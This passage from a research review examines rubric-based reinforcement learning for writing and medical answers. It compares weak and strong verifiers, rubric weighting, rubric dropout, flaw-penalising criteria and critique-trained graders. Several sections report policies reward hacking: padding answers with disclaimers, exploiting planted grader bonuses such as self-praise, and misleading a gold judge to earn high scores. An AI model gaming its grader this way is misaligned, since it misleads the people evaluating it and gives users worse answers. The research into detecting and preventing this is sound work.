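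The judges without a rubric still had instructions to pay special attention to factual errors and to score an answer that listed many items, several of them wrong, below a shorter, fully accurate one. This standard is reasonable for medical advice, but it directly penalises the kind of answer that the training produced. Judges with a neutral prompt might have preferred the untrained model less often.

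The decline was also milder on HealthBench's questions. The same training raised the HealthBench score by about ten percentage points, but the judges' ratings of overall quality fell slightly, by 0.24 points. Their ratings of factual correctness fell by 0.42, while those of completeness rose by 0.84.

Mahmoud and colleagues trace the problem to what the rubrics reward. A language model classified 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts. Presence-based criteria had 90.2% of the weight, and absence-based criteria had 8.6%. During training, the share of presence-based criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence-based criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

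These weights give the policy little incentive to avoid faults. The rise in presence-based criteria added about 13.4 points to the total score (0.902 × 14.9), while the fall in absence-based criteria subtracted less than 0.2. Even if the policy had started to fail every absence-based criterion it used to meet, its score would have dropped by only about 4.4 points.

Safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a doctor, gained more than any other type of criterion, rising from 25.6% to 60.4%. A policy can add these to almost any answer without additional medical knowledge. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Among answers to the same prompt, those that met more presence-based criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20), but the proportion of claims that were false hardly changed. Errors seem to have increased mainly because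 the answers contained more claims.

These are correlations, and Mahmoud and colleagues did not train on reweighted rubrics to test whether they are causal. They also ran each configuration only once, so chance differences between training runs could explain some of the smaller results.

The reference panel is also imperfect. Compared with about 3,200 expert judgments each in medicine and science, its members scored 79 to 81 out of 100 on macro-F1, which weights met and unmet criteria equally. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80 in both fields, about the same as the panel members, while GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. The gap between the two verifiers is much smaller on this measure than when they are compared with the panel, although the experts graded different prompts and answers by older models.

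Training with a more capable verifier doesn't always produce a better policy. Zhang and colleagues, whose method rewrites questions and rubrics together, replaced their training verifier with models of 32 billion and 235 billion parameters and a proprietary one, and the resulting policies were of similar quality. They argue that a verifier needs to apply the given rubric reliably, and that its general ability matters less. By contrast, *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that the choice of judge affected the policy under a fixed rubric. The two findings are compatible if Zhang and colleagues' criteria were clear enough for all three verifiers to apply reliably.

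### Adding a known flaw to the grader

GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B differ in many ways besides accuracy, so comparing them can't show which flaw produces which habit. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with a rubric-based judge and added one flaw to the judge at a time. Each flaw gave an answer an extra 0.5 points if it contained a chosen feature: certain words, blessing phrases, a fixed format or praise for the answer itself. They tested each flaw on medical questions and on instruction-following tasks.

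In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to produce the rewarded feature while its score without the bonus stopped rising or fell. Rewarding self-praise did the most damage. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8, a copy trained without a bonus scored 47.4, and a copy trained with a bonus for self-praise scored 36.1. Only the bonus differed between the two trained copies, so this is good evidence that a grader's preference can cause an empty habit and make answers worse. However, the bonus was large, because Wang and colleagues counted an answer as a success if it scored above 0.5 before the bonus was added. A real grader's preference for a grave tone is probably weaker and less consistent.

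The policies took between 68 and 478 updates to begin exploiting the flaws. Wang and colleagues relate this delay to how often each feature appeared in good answers early in training. They use an odds ratio:

$$\text{OR} = \frac{p_g/(1-p_g)}{p_b/(1-p_b)}$$

where $p_g$ is the share of good answers with the feature and $p_b$ the share of bad ones. If 30% of good essays and 20% of bad ones have a grave tone, the ratio is about 1.7. Training on real quality would then spread the grave tone as well, giving the policy more chances to discover any extra reward for it. On the instruction-following tasks, the rewarded words had a ratio of 1.09 and exploitation began at update 116, while self-praise had a ratio of 0.53 and began at 478. If the pattern holds for essays, a grader's weakness for features that good writers also use, such as technical terms, would affect a policy especially early. Six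 runs are too few to establish this.

### Judges that reason before scoring

A judge might be less likely to reward shallow text if it wrote out its reasoning before scoring. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this at Meta in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used GPT-OSS-120B as the gold judge, treating its scores as the true standard. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to imitate its scores from 0 to 9, and then used these models to train policies on general requests.

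Judges that gave scores without reasoning all led to over-optimisation, whatever their size. With larger judges, the peak was higher and the decline came later. Rubrics written by the gold judge made a judge with 14 billion parameters more accurate but did not prevent the decline. In the table, agreement is Krippendorff's alpha times 100, so 100 is perfect agreement.

| Training judge | Agreement with gold judge | Gold judge's scores for the policy |
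|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rise, then fall |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Rise, then fall |
| 8B, reasoning, not trained on gold judge's reasoning | 86.0 | Rise, then fall |
| 4B, reasoning, trained on gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Keep rising |
| 8B, reasoning, trained on gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Keep rising |

A judge's agreement before training did not predict the outcome of training with it, so an experimenter who chose a grader only by its agreement on existing answers could easily choose badly. The 14B judge with rubrics had the highest agreement of the five judges, yet the policies trained with it declined. Two reasoning judges had almost identical agreement, but training with them produced opposite results.

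The scores in the last two rows overstate how much reasoning judges improved the policies' answers. Liu and colleagues inspected 100 outputs from a policy trained with the 4B judge and found that it earned its high scores by misleading the gold judge, not by giving better answers. This policy, based on Llama-3.1-8B, also won about 90% of ArenaHard's creative-writing comparisons with Gemini 2.0 Flash, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The other two base models didn't do as well on that benchmark.

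This also affects how to read Mahmoud and colleagues' results, because their strong verifier was GPT-OSS-120B, the same model Liu and colleagues used as their gold judge. Mahmoud and colleagues also used a panel of judges from three companies, whose scores closely tracked the strong verifier's during training. Such a panel is a better safeguard than a second judge from the same company, but people still need to read a sample of the answers.

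### The same weak verifier with changing criteria

If a fixed set of criteria lets a policy learn one shortcut and repeat it, changing the criteria at each update might help, even without a better verifier. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and the RubricHub criteria as written, but ignored a random 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria at every update. They ignored the same criteria for all answers to the same prompt, so the scores remained comparable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then graded the policies' answers to new questions, using separate rubrics. The table gives Claude's scores for an 8-billion-parameter policy.

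| Field | Criteria dropped | Best score | Average over updates 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | None | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medicine | About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 |
| Medicine | About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science | None | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| Science | About 30% | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| Science | About 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout barely changed the best score in medicine and raised it by about two points in science. It mainly reduced the later decline. In science, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. At 60% dropout, which was tested only in medicine, the later average score was slightly worse than with no dropout, perhaps because too few criteria remained to represent a good answer.

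Yang and colleagues suggest that dropout makes the reward for a shortcut less reliable. If each criterion $k$ gives an answer a lead of $d_k$ weighted points over its group's average, and training drops each criterion with probability $f$, the lead has the following mean and variance:

$$\text{mean} = (1-f)\sum_k d_k, \qquad \text{variance} = f(1-f)\sum_k d_k^2$$

Suppose one answer leads by 6 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 2 points on each of three criteria. When training drops half the criteria at random, both have an average lead of 3, but the variance is 9 for the first and 3 for the second. The policy therefore gets a steadier reward for being better on several criteria. Yang and colleagues treat this as intuition, since GRPO later divides by the standard deviation, which complicates the calculation.

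The answers fit this explanation. Late in ordinary training, they were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer reached the length limit. Dropping half the criteria helped most where an answer needed real content. In science, Claude's acceptance rate rose from 41.9% to 55.9% for comparison criteria, but only from 59.5% to 63.4% for criteria that required an example.

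Randomly dropping criteria during training works less well when some are near-duplicates, because if one is dropped, the other can still reward the same shortcut. If two duplicates are each dropped independently with probability 0.5, both are missing only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore grouped similar criteria and kept or dropped each group as a whole, which raised the later scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points in the runs they compared.

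Most of these results come from single runs. For a medical policy with 4 billion parameters, the later average was 23.2 without dropout. Two runs that each dropped about half the criteria had later averages of 26.2 and 23.1, so the 3-point gain in the first did not recur in the second. The medical gains could therefore be chance. The 7-point science gain is harder to dismiss, and policies of all three sizes improved in science.

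### What a partial improvement implies

The difference between Mahmoud and colleagues' results with weak and strong verifiers favours the training-signal account. With the same starting model and rubrics, the more accurate verifier reduced the loss of quality by more than half in medicine and about four fifths in science. Chance variation between single runs might explain part of the difference.

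The untrained model's success also counts against the missing-understanding account. Before training, the model could already write answers that judges without the rubric preferred to those of every trained copy, so it didn't need more knowledge to avoid the later padding and disclaimers. Some of the decline could still come from the training procedure itself, because no copy was trained on random rewards for comparison. The "untrained" model had also been through earlier instruction training, so its remaining faults may have come from previous rewards, missing knowledge or both.

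But if the training-signal account is right, a better reward should make the text less hollow than it was at the start, not just prevent a decline. Supporters of the missing-understanding account can point out that even after training with the strong verifier, the model met only 33.7% of the criteria that required a specific factual statement and 39.1% of those that tested correctness. The larger policies, which presumably knew more, also earned higher scores from the panel when trained with the same weak verifier.

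With the medical rubric in its prompt, the untrained model earned 75% of the available reward from the panel, compared with 25% without it. This gain may overstate how much of the missing content the model could have supplied on its own, because nearly half the weight was for specific statements it could copy from the rubric, such as "plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy". Asking the model plain factual questions without the rubric would show how many of the missing statements it could already have supplied.

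Supporters of the training-signal account can reply that the verifier is only part of the grader, and that the rubric was still rewarding the wrong things. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier errors, similarly concludes from the same experiment that a better verifier does not fix a badly specified rubric. The balance of weights in the rubric gives this explanation some support, but it was proposed after the result was known. To test it, an experimenter could keep GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier and give faults much more weight. If judges without the rubric still preferred the untrained model, it would be much harder to blame the balance of weights.

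## Training with rubrics that reward different things

In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical rubrics, 90.2% of the weight rewarded answers for including something, and the answers still got longer and worse even when the verifier was accurate. If the rubric caused this, its criteria need to change. Li and colleagues, who argue that a poor reward model keeps language models from writing well, derived new criteria from expert prose.

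They first checked how existing graders treat such prose. They removed one section (the abstract, introduction, related work or conclusion) from each of a set of computer science papers. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 then wrote a replacement of similar length, using the rest of the paper. The same two models compared the replacements with the originals, in both orders to cancel any preference for the first text. Without a rubric, the models preferred the replacement in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on the writer and the judge. When they scored the texts with a model-written rubric for each paper, the replacement scored higher every time.

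These figures show a failure only if the originals were better, and Li and colleagues do not report having human readers check this. They chose the 13 papers from 400 because Muse Spark 1.1, a model from Meta, rated their writing highest. GPT-5.6 may write a better abstract than some computer scientists do. A judge that undervalues human text can still rank a policy's own answers correctly, which is all GRPO requires. Qwen3-235B showed this bias in Zhao and colleagues' comparison of literature reviews but still ranked AI systems well.

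The content of the rubrics is better evidence that something was wrong. They mostly listed claims, methods and results for the section to mention. A model could earn all of these points by writing what Li and colleagues call a "mini-paper", a section that summarises the rest of the paper. The human author lost points for leaving out details that belonged in other sections.

### Learning criteria from expert text

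Li and colleagues improved the prompt that produces the criteria, which they call the meta-prompt, rather than writing better criteria by hand. Given this prompt, a model reads a paper with one section missing and writes four to six weighted criteria for that section. A judge scores the original section and a model's version from 0 to 10 on each criterion. A program takes the weighted average of each text's scores and multiplies it by a length factor, which is 1 for texts between 88% and 115% of the target length and falls to zero over a further 20%. The human–model gap is the original's final score minus the model's.

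Kimi K2.6, acting as the optimiser, then revised the meta-prompt to widen this gap. It received the average scores and, for each training example, the names of the criteria and the judge's brief reasons, starting with the worst failures. It did not receive the texts. Its instructions were to widen the gap "for genuine-quality reasons, not superficial tells", and a length limit forced it to merge demands instead of adding one for every failure.

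The first trial used 32 sections from eight papers for learning and 20 from five others for validation. Muse Spark wrote the criteria and the competing sections, and also judged them. Over five revisions, the validation gap rose from −4.2 to +2.76. Most of the change came from the model's average score, which fell from 7.6 to 2.7, while the human average rose from 3.4 to 5.0.

The meta-prompt with the widest gap suggests four criteria:

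| Criterion | Weight | What earns credit |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | 35–40% | Only content that belongs in this section |
| Selection | 25–30% | Choosing the few points the section needs and connecting them |
| Concision | 15–20% | No repetition, stock openings or universal truths |
| Precision | 10–15% | The specific details the section needs, but no finer ones |

These criteria reverse the incentive in Mahmoud and colleagues' rubrics, because adding another accurate fact can lower the score. The concision criterion also directly penalises some hollow text, since many grand openings state universal truths.

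However, the large weight on scope could encourage a different kind of empty writing. The meta-prompt ranks a passage with accurate but misplaced detail below one that is "slightly generic" but in scope, and it bars exact results from abstracts, apart from broad gains. In an abstract about forgetting, "people who learned a second list recalled 20% fewer words" could lose points, while the less informative "learning similar material impairs recall" would not.

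### Results on papers, stories and Wikipedia

Li and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-27B with GRPO, sampling 16 answers per prompt and using a much larger Qwen model as the judge. After the first round of training, they learned a second set of rubrics aimed at the faults that remained, and trained the model on both sets. They learned a third set in the same way but used it only for testing. GPT-5.6 replaced the training judge for the evaluation. The table scales every score so that the human original gets 10.

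| Writer | First rubrics | Second rubrics | Third rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, untrained | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| After the first round | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
| After the second round | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9.4 | 11.2 | 9.6 |
| GPT-5.6 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 9.4 |

The first round of training replaced old faults with new ones. The model's score on the first rubrics rose above the human level, but its score on the second set fell from 10.4 to 7.0. Another round restored that score and kept the earlier gain. This fits the training-signal account, because the model could write without the new faults once the reward penalised them.

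The third set of rubrics gives the fairest of these scores, because the model never trained on it and Li and colleagues designed it to expose the trained model's remaining faults. The score on this set still rose from 8.4 to 9.6. But the same procedure produced all three sets, so the third probably also favors scope and selection, and a high score on it doesn't show that an independent expert would rate the writing highly.

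Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with stories and Wikipedia articles, using only one round of training. For stories, the model read about 2,500 words of a public-domain novel by a Nobel laureate or an early Pulitzer winner and wrote the next 300 or so. For Wikipedia, it wrote a section of a highly rated but little-read article, given the article's title and the section heading (an appendix also mentions the preceding text). The researchers removed examples from both sets that a model could recite from memory.

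| Task | Before training | After training | Best other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper sections (lowest of the three scores) | 8.1 | 9.6 | 9.4 (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| Stories | 2.8 | 8.2 | 6.8 (Claude Opus 5) |
| Wikipedia sections | 2.7 | 4.0 | 8.9 (GPT-5.6) |

The last two rows use rubrics from the same meta-prompts as the training rubrics, but a different judge. The rise from 2.8 to 8.2 therefore mainly shows that the policy learned what those rubrics reward.

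The researchers' own judgments provide some independent evidence. In blind comparisons of sections from their papers, they preferred the trained model to the untrained one by 16 to 2, and for stories by 19 to 1. Chance is not a plausible explanation for such one-sided results, and the length targets make it unlikely that longer answers explain them. But the researchers developed the method and knew which faults it was supposed to remove, so their taste may match the rubrics better than other experts' would. They report no comparison between the trained model and the human originals.

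The reasons readers gave suggest that some hollow text disappeared after training. They criticised the untrained model's papers for poor focus and needless detail, and its stories for failing to match the author's style. They also noticed weak similes, such as "the air hung over the table like a warm cloth". However, nobody counted empty or unsupported claims before and after training.

Li and colleagues also maintain that training with an ordinary rubric produces more slop, but they don't report results for a copy of the model trained that way, which is the comparison most important to their argument. Their results show that Qwen3.5-27B can write better papers and stories than it usually does, but not how much of the improvement came from the new criteria. Any further training on the same tasks might have produced some of it.

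### Why Wikipedia articles improved less

Li and colleagues attribute the small gain on Wikipedia to the weakness of the model or of the judge that supplied the training scores, with more emphasis on the judge. Their measurements make the judge an incomplete explanation. With the training rubrics, the judge's scores showed a human–model gap of 1.10 on Wikipedia, 42% of the gap in GPT-5.6's scores. On stories, where training worked well, the gap was 2.22, or 49% of GPT-5.6's. There was less of a difference to detect on Wikipedia, but the judge was only slightly worse at detecting it relative to GPT-5.6.

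Missing knowledge could explain the difference more simply. A model that writes the conclusion of a paper has the rest of the paper in its prompt, and a model that continues a story can invent what happens next. An encyclopedia section on an obscure subject requires facts that a model with 27 billion parameters may not have. The learned rubrics do not supply these facts, because the rubric writer did not see the expert's text. If so, the missing-understanding account would be closest to right on the Wikipedia task. Asking the model factual questions about the articles could test this explanation, but Li and colleagues do not report doing so.

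The untrained model was also a poor judge. When it applied the learned rubrics, it scored Muse Spark's stories 0.55 points above the novelists' on average, and Muse Spark's Wikipedia sections 0.39 points above the originals. Yet its own stories improved when it was trained on a stronger judge's scores. A model may therefore be capable of better writing than it can recognise. If so, failing a recognition test before training is weak evidence that training will fail.

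### Quality or human authorship

A rubric can rank experts above models because it rewards better writing or because it rewards signs of human authorship. The second possibility is a serious concern here because the revised meta-prompt includes an instruction to write rubrics that separate excellent human writing from "competent model completions". A policy trained on such rubrics might learn to produce text that seems human but has no more substance.

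To test this, Li and colleagues compared GPT-5.6's sections with human papers of high, medium and low quality. The best papers outscored GPT-5.6's sections by 1.39 points, the middle group by 0.95 and the worst by 0.37. Human authorship alone can't explain why the gap varied, since people wrote all the papers. However, Muse Spark had sorted the papers by quality, so the result may only show that the rubric scores match Muse Spark's ratings. Even the worst papers scored slightly higher than GPT-5.6's sections, which could mean that the sections were written less well or that the rubrics partly rewarded human authorship.

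The second set of rubrics is better evidence against a general preference for human authors. Leaving aside the trained model, seven of the nine models in the comparison scored above the human originals on it. Li and colleagues designed this set to find the faults of one partly trained model, and other models mostly didn't have those faults. The rubrics therefore measured whatever distinguished that model from the experts at the time, rather than quality in general. This makes them useful for training but a poor basis for ranking other writers.

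The style of the trained model's stories provides another test:

| Feature | Human authors | Before training | After training | With code-based reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words per sentence | 17.1 | 13.4 | 27.1 | 19.7 |
| Paragraphs | 6.9 | 5.1 | 3.6 | 5.7 |
| Semicolons per 100 words | 0.91 | 0.15 | 1.44 | 0.93 |
| Rubric score | 10.0 | 2.8 | 8.2 | 8.2 |

If the rubrics had rewarded an accurate imitation of human style, these numbers should have moved closer to the authors'. Sentence length and semicolon use moved towards the authors' numbers but went far past them, and paragraphing moved further away. The policy seems to have exaggerated the style of early twentieth-century novels, a mild form of over-optimisation that the rubric score did not reveal.

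The last column shows the effect of a correction. A short program compared 12 surface features of each story with those of the author's own continuation, and the training reward became

$$r = r_{\text{rubric}} \times \frac{1}{12}\sum_{f=1}^{12} s_f$$

where $s_f$ is 1 if feature $f$ lies within one standard deviation of the author's value and falls steadily to a minimum at four. The features moved closer to the authors', and the rubric score stayed at 8.2. The long sentences were therefore unnecessary for a high score. This correction deliberately rewards human surface style, so it can limit exaggeration but can't make a story less hollow.

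A more decisive test would remove authorship from the comparison by having experts rank pairs of human sections and, separately, pairs of model sections. If the rubric scores matched the experts' rankings within both groups, the scores would have to reflect something other than whether a human or a model wrote the text.

### Rewarding a plain style

In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) addressed the machine-like tone of model prose more directly. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model, on about 5,000 examples, with a collection of more than 10,000 rubrics written by people, models or both. The model's average score across seven tests of writing, emotional understanding and instruction following rose from 65.3 to 70.5. The two writing benchmarks improved by about four points each. The largest gain, 13 points, was on Judgemark, which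 tests how well a model grades writing.

One of their rubrics rewards a style called "Plain Narrative". It scores voice, ideas and language separately from 1 to 5. High marks require physical detail, short sentences, restrained emotion and insights that emerge from experience rather than from lecturing. The rubric penalises clichés and generic statements about life or wisdom, so a text would lose marks for "the quiet architecture through which the self makes room for its own becoming".

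This rubric still grades style, and it explicitly puts authenticity of style ahead of technical correctness. An answer about forgetting could begin "My grandmother peeled potatoes by the window. She forgot my name in March. The potatoes still got peeled." This has short sentences, concrete objects and calm acceptance, but it doesn't explain why people forget. A policy trained only on this rubric could learn to write hollow text in plain words.

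An example from Huang and colleagues shows how hard it is to change even the tone. When they asked the trained model when it had felt most alive, its reply was titled "The Moment the Mountain Spoke Back" and began with an alpine wind that "ceased its whisper". They present the reply as an illustration of a less machine-like style, but many readers would probably disagree. The experience it describes is also invented.

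Huang and colleagues also encountered reward hacking, especially in early runs that trained only a few abilities. The policy quickly learned to satisfy particular criteria without improving. They examined the answers with unusually high rewards, sorted the recurring tricks into types, and wrote a separate rubric to detect them, which they used in all later stages of training. In their system, failing a critical criterion such as this one can cancel the credit from all the others. They report that this defence prevented sudden jumps in reward and made longer training possible.

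With a veto, an answer can no longer offset a serious fault with points from other criteria. But the verifier's mistakes do more harm, since a single wrongly flagged fault can take away a good answer's entire reward. The veto also covers only tricks that the researchers have already seen, so they have to keep reading the policy's answers.

### Penalising flaws instead of rewarding qualities

Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of criteria in *RARE* while keeping most other things the same. They trained Qwen3-4B to write video scripts from short requests. GPT-5.4 wrote an initial rubric for each request, and Qwen3.7-Plus scored eight scripts at a time. When all eight got full marks on one or more criteria, GPT-5.4 compared the scripts and replaced up to three of those criteria with new ones that had the same maximum scores.

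In one version, each new criterion described a desirable quality, and scripts earned points for showing it. In another, each described a flaw in the current scripts, and scripts earned full marks for avoiding it. A third version used both kinds of criteria. GPT-5.4 scored the final scripts on twelve fixed measures, and the table gives the average scores out of 100 across three types of video.

| Training reward | Score |
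|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 63.7 |
| Fixed rubric | 72.0 |
| New criteria reward qualities | 74.0 |
| New criteria mix the two | 74.6 |
| New criteria penalise flaws | 75.8 |

The trained models' scores are averages of four runs, so they are more reliable than the single-run scores in many similar experiments. Most of the improvement came from the fixed rubric, but penalising flaws added 3.8 points, nearly twice the 2.0 points added by rewarding further qualities.

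GPT-5.4 wrote the criteria and scored the results, so the policy may have learned that model's particular preferences. Two further checks reduce this concern. Claude Sonnet 5 also preferred the scripts trained with penalties to those trained with the fixed rubric. Five doctoral students in computer science compared 60 pairs without knowing which script was which. The majority favoured the penalty version in 38 pairs and the fixed version in 13, and the other nine were ties or unresolved. These readers were not screenwriters, and the comparison did not match scripts for length.

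Gunjal and colleagues' pitfalls made no difference, probably because a model wrote them before training, whereas Tian and colleagues' penalties describe flaws that have just appeared in the policy's answers. A penalty also leaves open how to fix the flaw. If a script's ending is unexplained, the policy can avoid the penalty by adding a clue, changing the ending or removing the mystery.

Penalties also separated the scripts better. After a replacement, the eight scripts received different scores 78.2% of the time when the new criteria described flaws and 67.5% of the time when they described qualities. In the mixed version, where both kinds of criteria applied to the same scripts, scores varied 19% more on the flaw criteria than on the quality criteria. However, GPT-5.4 chose which differences to describe as flaws and which as qualities, so it may have described the most obvious ones as flaws.

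One replacement criterion detected a clear case of hollow depth. Under the old criterion, all eight scripts for a ghost story got full marks for including the elements the user had requested. The new one checked whether the ending explained the earlier events. One script scored zero because it revealed that the ghost was a fear of failure, which sounds profound but leaves the supernatural events unexplained. Another, whose ending accounted for the clues, still got full marks.

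The published examples show a similar change after training. One user wanted a fairy tale about a chicken whose very long legs prove useful at night. In the untrained model's version, "its toes lift the moonlight, as though writing a little unsigned poem", but the legs do nothing useful. In the trained model's version, the chicken presses open a box with its leg and returns the children's lost toys. Tian and colleagues selected six pairs in which the trained script scored higher, so the examples show what can improve but not how often it does. The trained scripts still contain inflated lines.

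The separate measures show which problems remained. These are the scores for live-action scripts, with Qwen3.8-Max, a much stronger model, for comparison:

| Measure | Untrained | Fixed rubric | Flaws penalised | Qwen3.8-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers the request | 78.4 | 95.2 | 94.0 | 99.7 |
| Distinctive | 80.8 | 94.3 | 97.0 | 100.0 |
| Events follow logically | 33.5 | 43.1 | 50.3 | 85.6 |
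| Ending resolves earlier events | 49.4 | 51.5 | 56.3 | 77.5 |
| Details stay consistent | 50.3 | 48.2 | 50.0 | 81.4 |

Training brought the small model close to the larger one in covering the request and seeming distinctive. It also made the events in the small model's scripts more logical, though still far less so than the larger model's, and it did not improve consistency between scenes. A script can seem distinctive through its images alone, but making its events follow from one another requires keeping track of the whole story. Better criteria can therefore reduce hollow text in a small model but still leave much of it.

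This remainder could reflect missing ability or criteria that still don't reward the right things. *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a diagnostic that could help separate the two. The model being trained writes some answers from the question alone and others with the rubric in its prompt. If answers meet a criterion only when the model can see the rubric, the method treats that criterion as learnable. If no answer meets it either way, the method treats it as too hard for now, and a model rewrites it so that partial progress meets it.

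The model can copy facts from the rubric, but a criterion such as "the ending explains the earlier events" contains no plot details to copy. If Qwen3-4B met that criterion only after seeing it, that would mean the model already had the ability but wasn't using it.

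## Training against expert scores and written critiques

Li and colleagues at FAIR took their criteria from texts that experts had written. Experts can also grade the policy's own answers, but reinforcement learning needs tens of thousands of grades, far more than a few experts can supply. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested ways to get more from a small number of expert judgments. They used strong language models in place of human experts, so they could also test having the expert grade every answer, which would be impractical with people.

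In the first task, Qwen3-8B wrote short stories of about 1,000 words. Claude Opus 4.1, acting as the expert, wrote a critique of each story, reasoned about the score and then gave a number from 0 to 100. In the second task, Claude Haiku 4.5 read proposals for research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, and planned the best first experiment for each. Claude Opus 4.5 graded the plans in a similar way.

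Ye and Benton first trained each policy directly on the expert's scores. After roughly 100,000 graded answers, the average score had risen by 39 points for stories and 18 points for plans. Further training led to mode collapse, in which a policy's answers lose their variety. The researchers stopped each run by hand based on how far the collapse had gone and treated the score at that point as the highest achievable.

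The weak grader was the policy's starting model, given the same grading instructions as the expert. Training against it raised the expert's score at first, but within a few hundred updates the policy over-optimised and the expert's score fell. Ye and Benton used the last score before the decline as this method's result.

To compare methods, they used the performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the achievable gain that a method delivers:

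$$\text{PGR} = \frac{S_{\text{method}} - S_{\text{start}}}{S_{\text{max}} - S_{\text{start}}}$$

Suppose the untrained model's stories average 40 and direct training raises them to 79. A method that reaches 53.7 gains 13.7 of the 39 points, so its PGR is 35%. The weak grader recovered 8% of the gap for stories, or about 3 points, and 39% for plans, or about 7 points.

### Rubrics and fine-tuned graders

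Ye and Benton tried to improve the weak grader by giving it better instructions and by fine-tuning it on the expert's critiques.

| Training reward | Stories: gap recovered | Plans: gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's scores | 100% | 100% |
| Weak grader | 8% | 39% |
| Weak grader with expert's rubrics | Up to 35% | About 35% |
| Grader fine-tuned on fewer critiques | About 80% | 100% |
| Grader fine-tuned on more critiques | 100% | 100% |

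The expert model wrote each rubric after reading ten answers, its own critiques of them and the weak grader's critiques. The rubric gave the weak grader instructions meant to bring its scores closer to the expert's. In the story task, the researchers generated 20 rubrics this way, tested them on 800 expert-graded stories and averaged the scores from the best three. When training stopped helping, they repeated the process on the policy's latest stories.

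The rubrics needed about 3,000 expert grades, a fiftieth of the number used in direct training. Most of these grades were used to choose between rubrics and check for over-optimisation. Nearly all the improvement came in the first round. For research plans, the rubrics did no better than the weak grader's original instructions. Showing the weak grader complete examples of the expert's grading also mostly failed, although two examples for each story topic recovered about 35%.

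Fine-tuning worked much better. Ye and Benton trained a copy of the weak grader to reproduce the expert's full critiques and scores, and updated it every few hundred steps with critiques of the policy's newest answers. For stories, 3,000 critiques at the start and 1,500 in each later round recovered about 80% of the gap. Starting with 20,000 and adding 10,000 per round recovered all of it. The grader had only 8 billion parameters, so a small model can learn to apply much of a larger model's judgment. However, fine-tuning on only a small sample of critiques initially made the grader agree less with the expert.

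The researchers also trained a grader for the story task to predict only the expert's score. It was trained on as many graded stories as the most successful fine-tuned grader, but the policy over-optimised against it within 200 steps in every round. Each update to the grader brought its scores back into line with the expert's, and then the agreement collapsed again.

The policy received only numbers in all of these runs. By the rule of thumb of one bit per scored answer, 100,000 answers carry about 12 kilobytes of information, too little to teach a model much new subject matter. Qwen3-8B had the same knowledge whether it gained 3 points from the weak grader or 39 from the expert. This difference supports the training-signal account, at least for the kind of quality that Opus 4.1's scores measure. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, but they report that results differed much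 less between runs of the same method than between methods.

### Why a critique carries more than a number

A single score contains little information. When Opus 4.1 graded the same story repeatedly, its scores had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points. If the quality of the stories had a standard deviation of 15 (an assumed figure) and both followed normal distributions, one score would carry about

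$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\left(1 + \frac{15^2}{4.5^2}\right) \approx 1.8 \text{ bits}$$

That is less information than the answers to two yes-or-no questions. A critique of several hundred words can contain far more and can also identify what caused the score.

Suppose an expert scores two essays on forgetting, giving 35 to a hollow one and 70 to a sound one, and the hollow essay is shorter. A grader trained on the scores may learn to mark short essays down. This works until the policy starts writing long hollow essays, which then earn high rewards. If the expert also writes "the second paragraph calls forgetting an architecture but never explains why it happens", a grader trained on that comment can learn to check for the missing explanation, whatever the essay's length.

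Another of Ye and Benton's experiments suggests that the written comments matter more than the score. They showed the weak grader the expert's critique without the score and had it write its own assessment. They discarded assessments that mentioned the critique, then fine-tuned the grader on the rest. This recovered about 80% of the gap, as much as including the scores did. The result is encouraging for work with human experts, who may find it easier to explain what is wrong with an essay than to decide whether it deserves 62 or 65.

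Graders trained on critiques also write out their reasoning before scoring, and this alone might have made them harder to exploit than the score-only grader. Liu and colleagues' results make this less likely, since their reasoning judges led to over-optimisation unless the judges had trained on the gold judge's reasoning. The content of the expert's critiques therefore seems to matter, as well as reasoning before scoring.

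### Predicting whether a grader will help

Ye and Benton also asked whether an experimenter can tell how useful a grader is without running the training. If one update changes each answer's probability in proportion to its advantage under the weak grader, $A_{\text{weak}}$, then the expected change in the expert's average score is approximately

$$\Delta J \approx \eta\, \mathbb{E}\left[R_{\text{expert}}\, A_{\text{weak}}\right]$$

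where $\eta$ is the size of the update and $R_{\text{expert}}$ is the expert's score. In the earlier example with four answers about forgetting, grader 1 gave scores of 8, 6, 4 and 2, and grader 2 gave 2, 4, 8 and 6. If grader 2 is the expert and training uses grader 1, the average product is about −1.8 and the correlation is −0.8, so the expert's score should fall.

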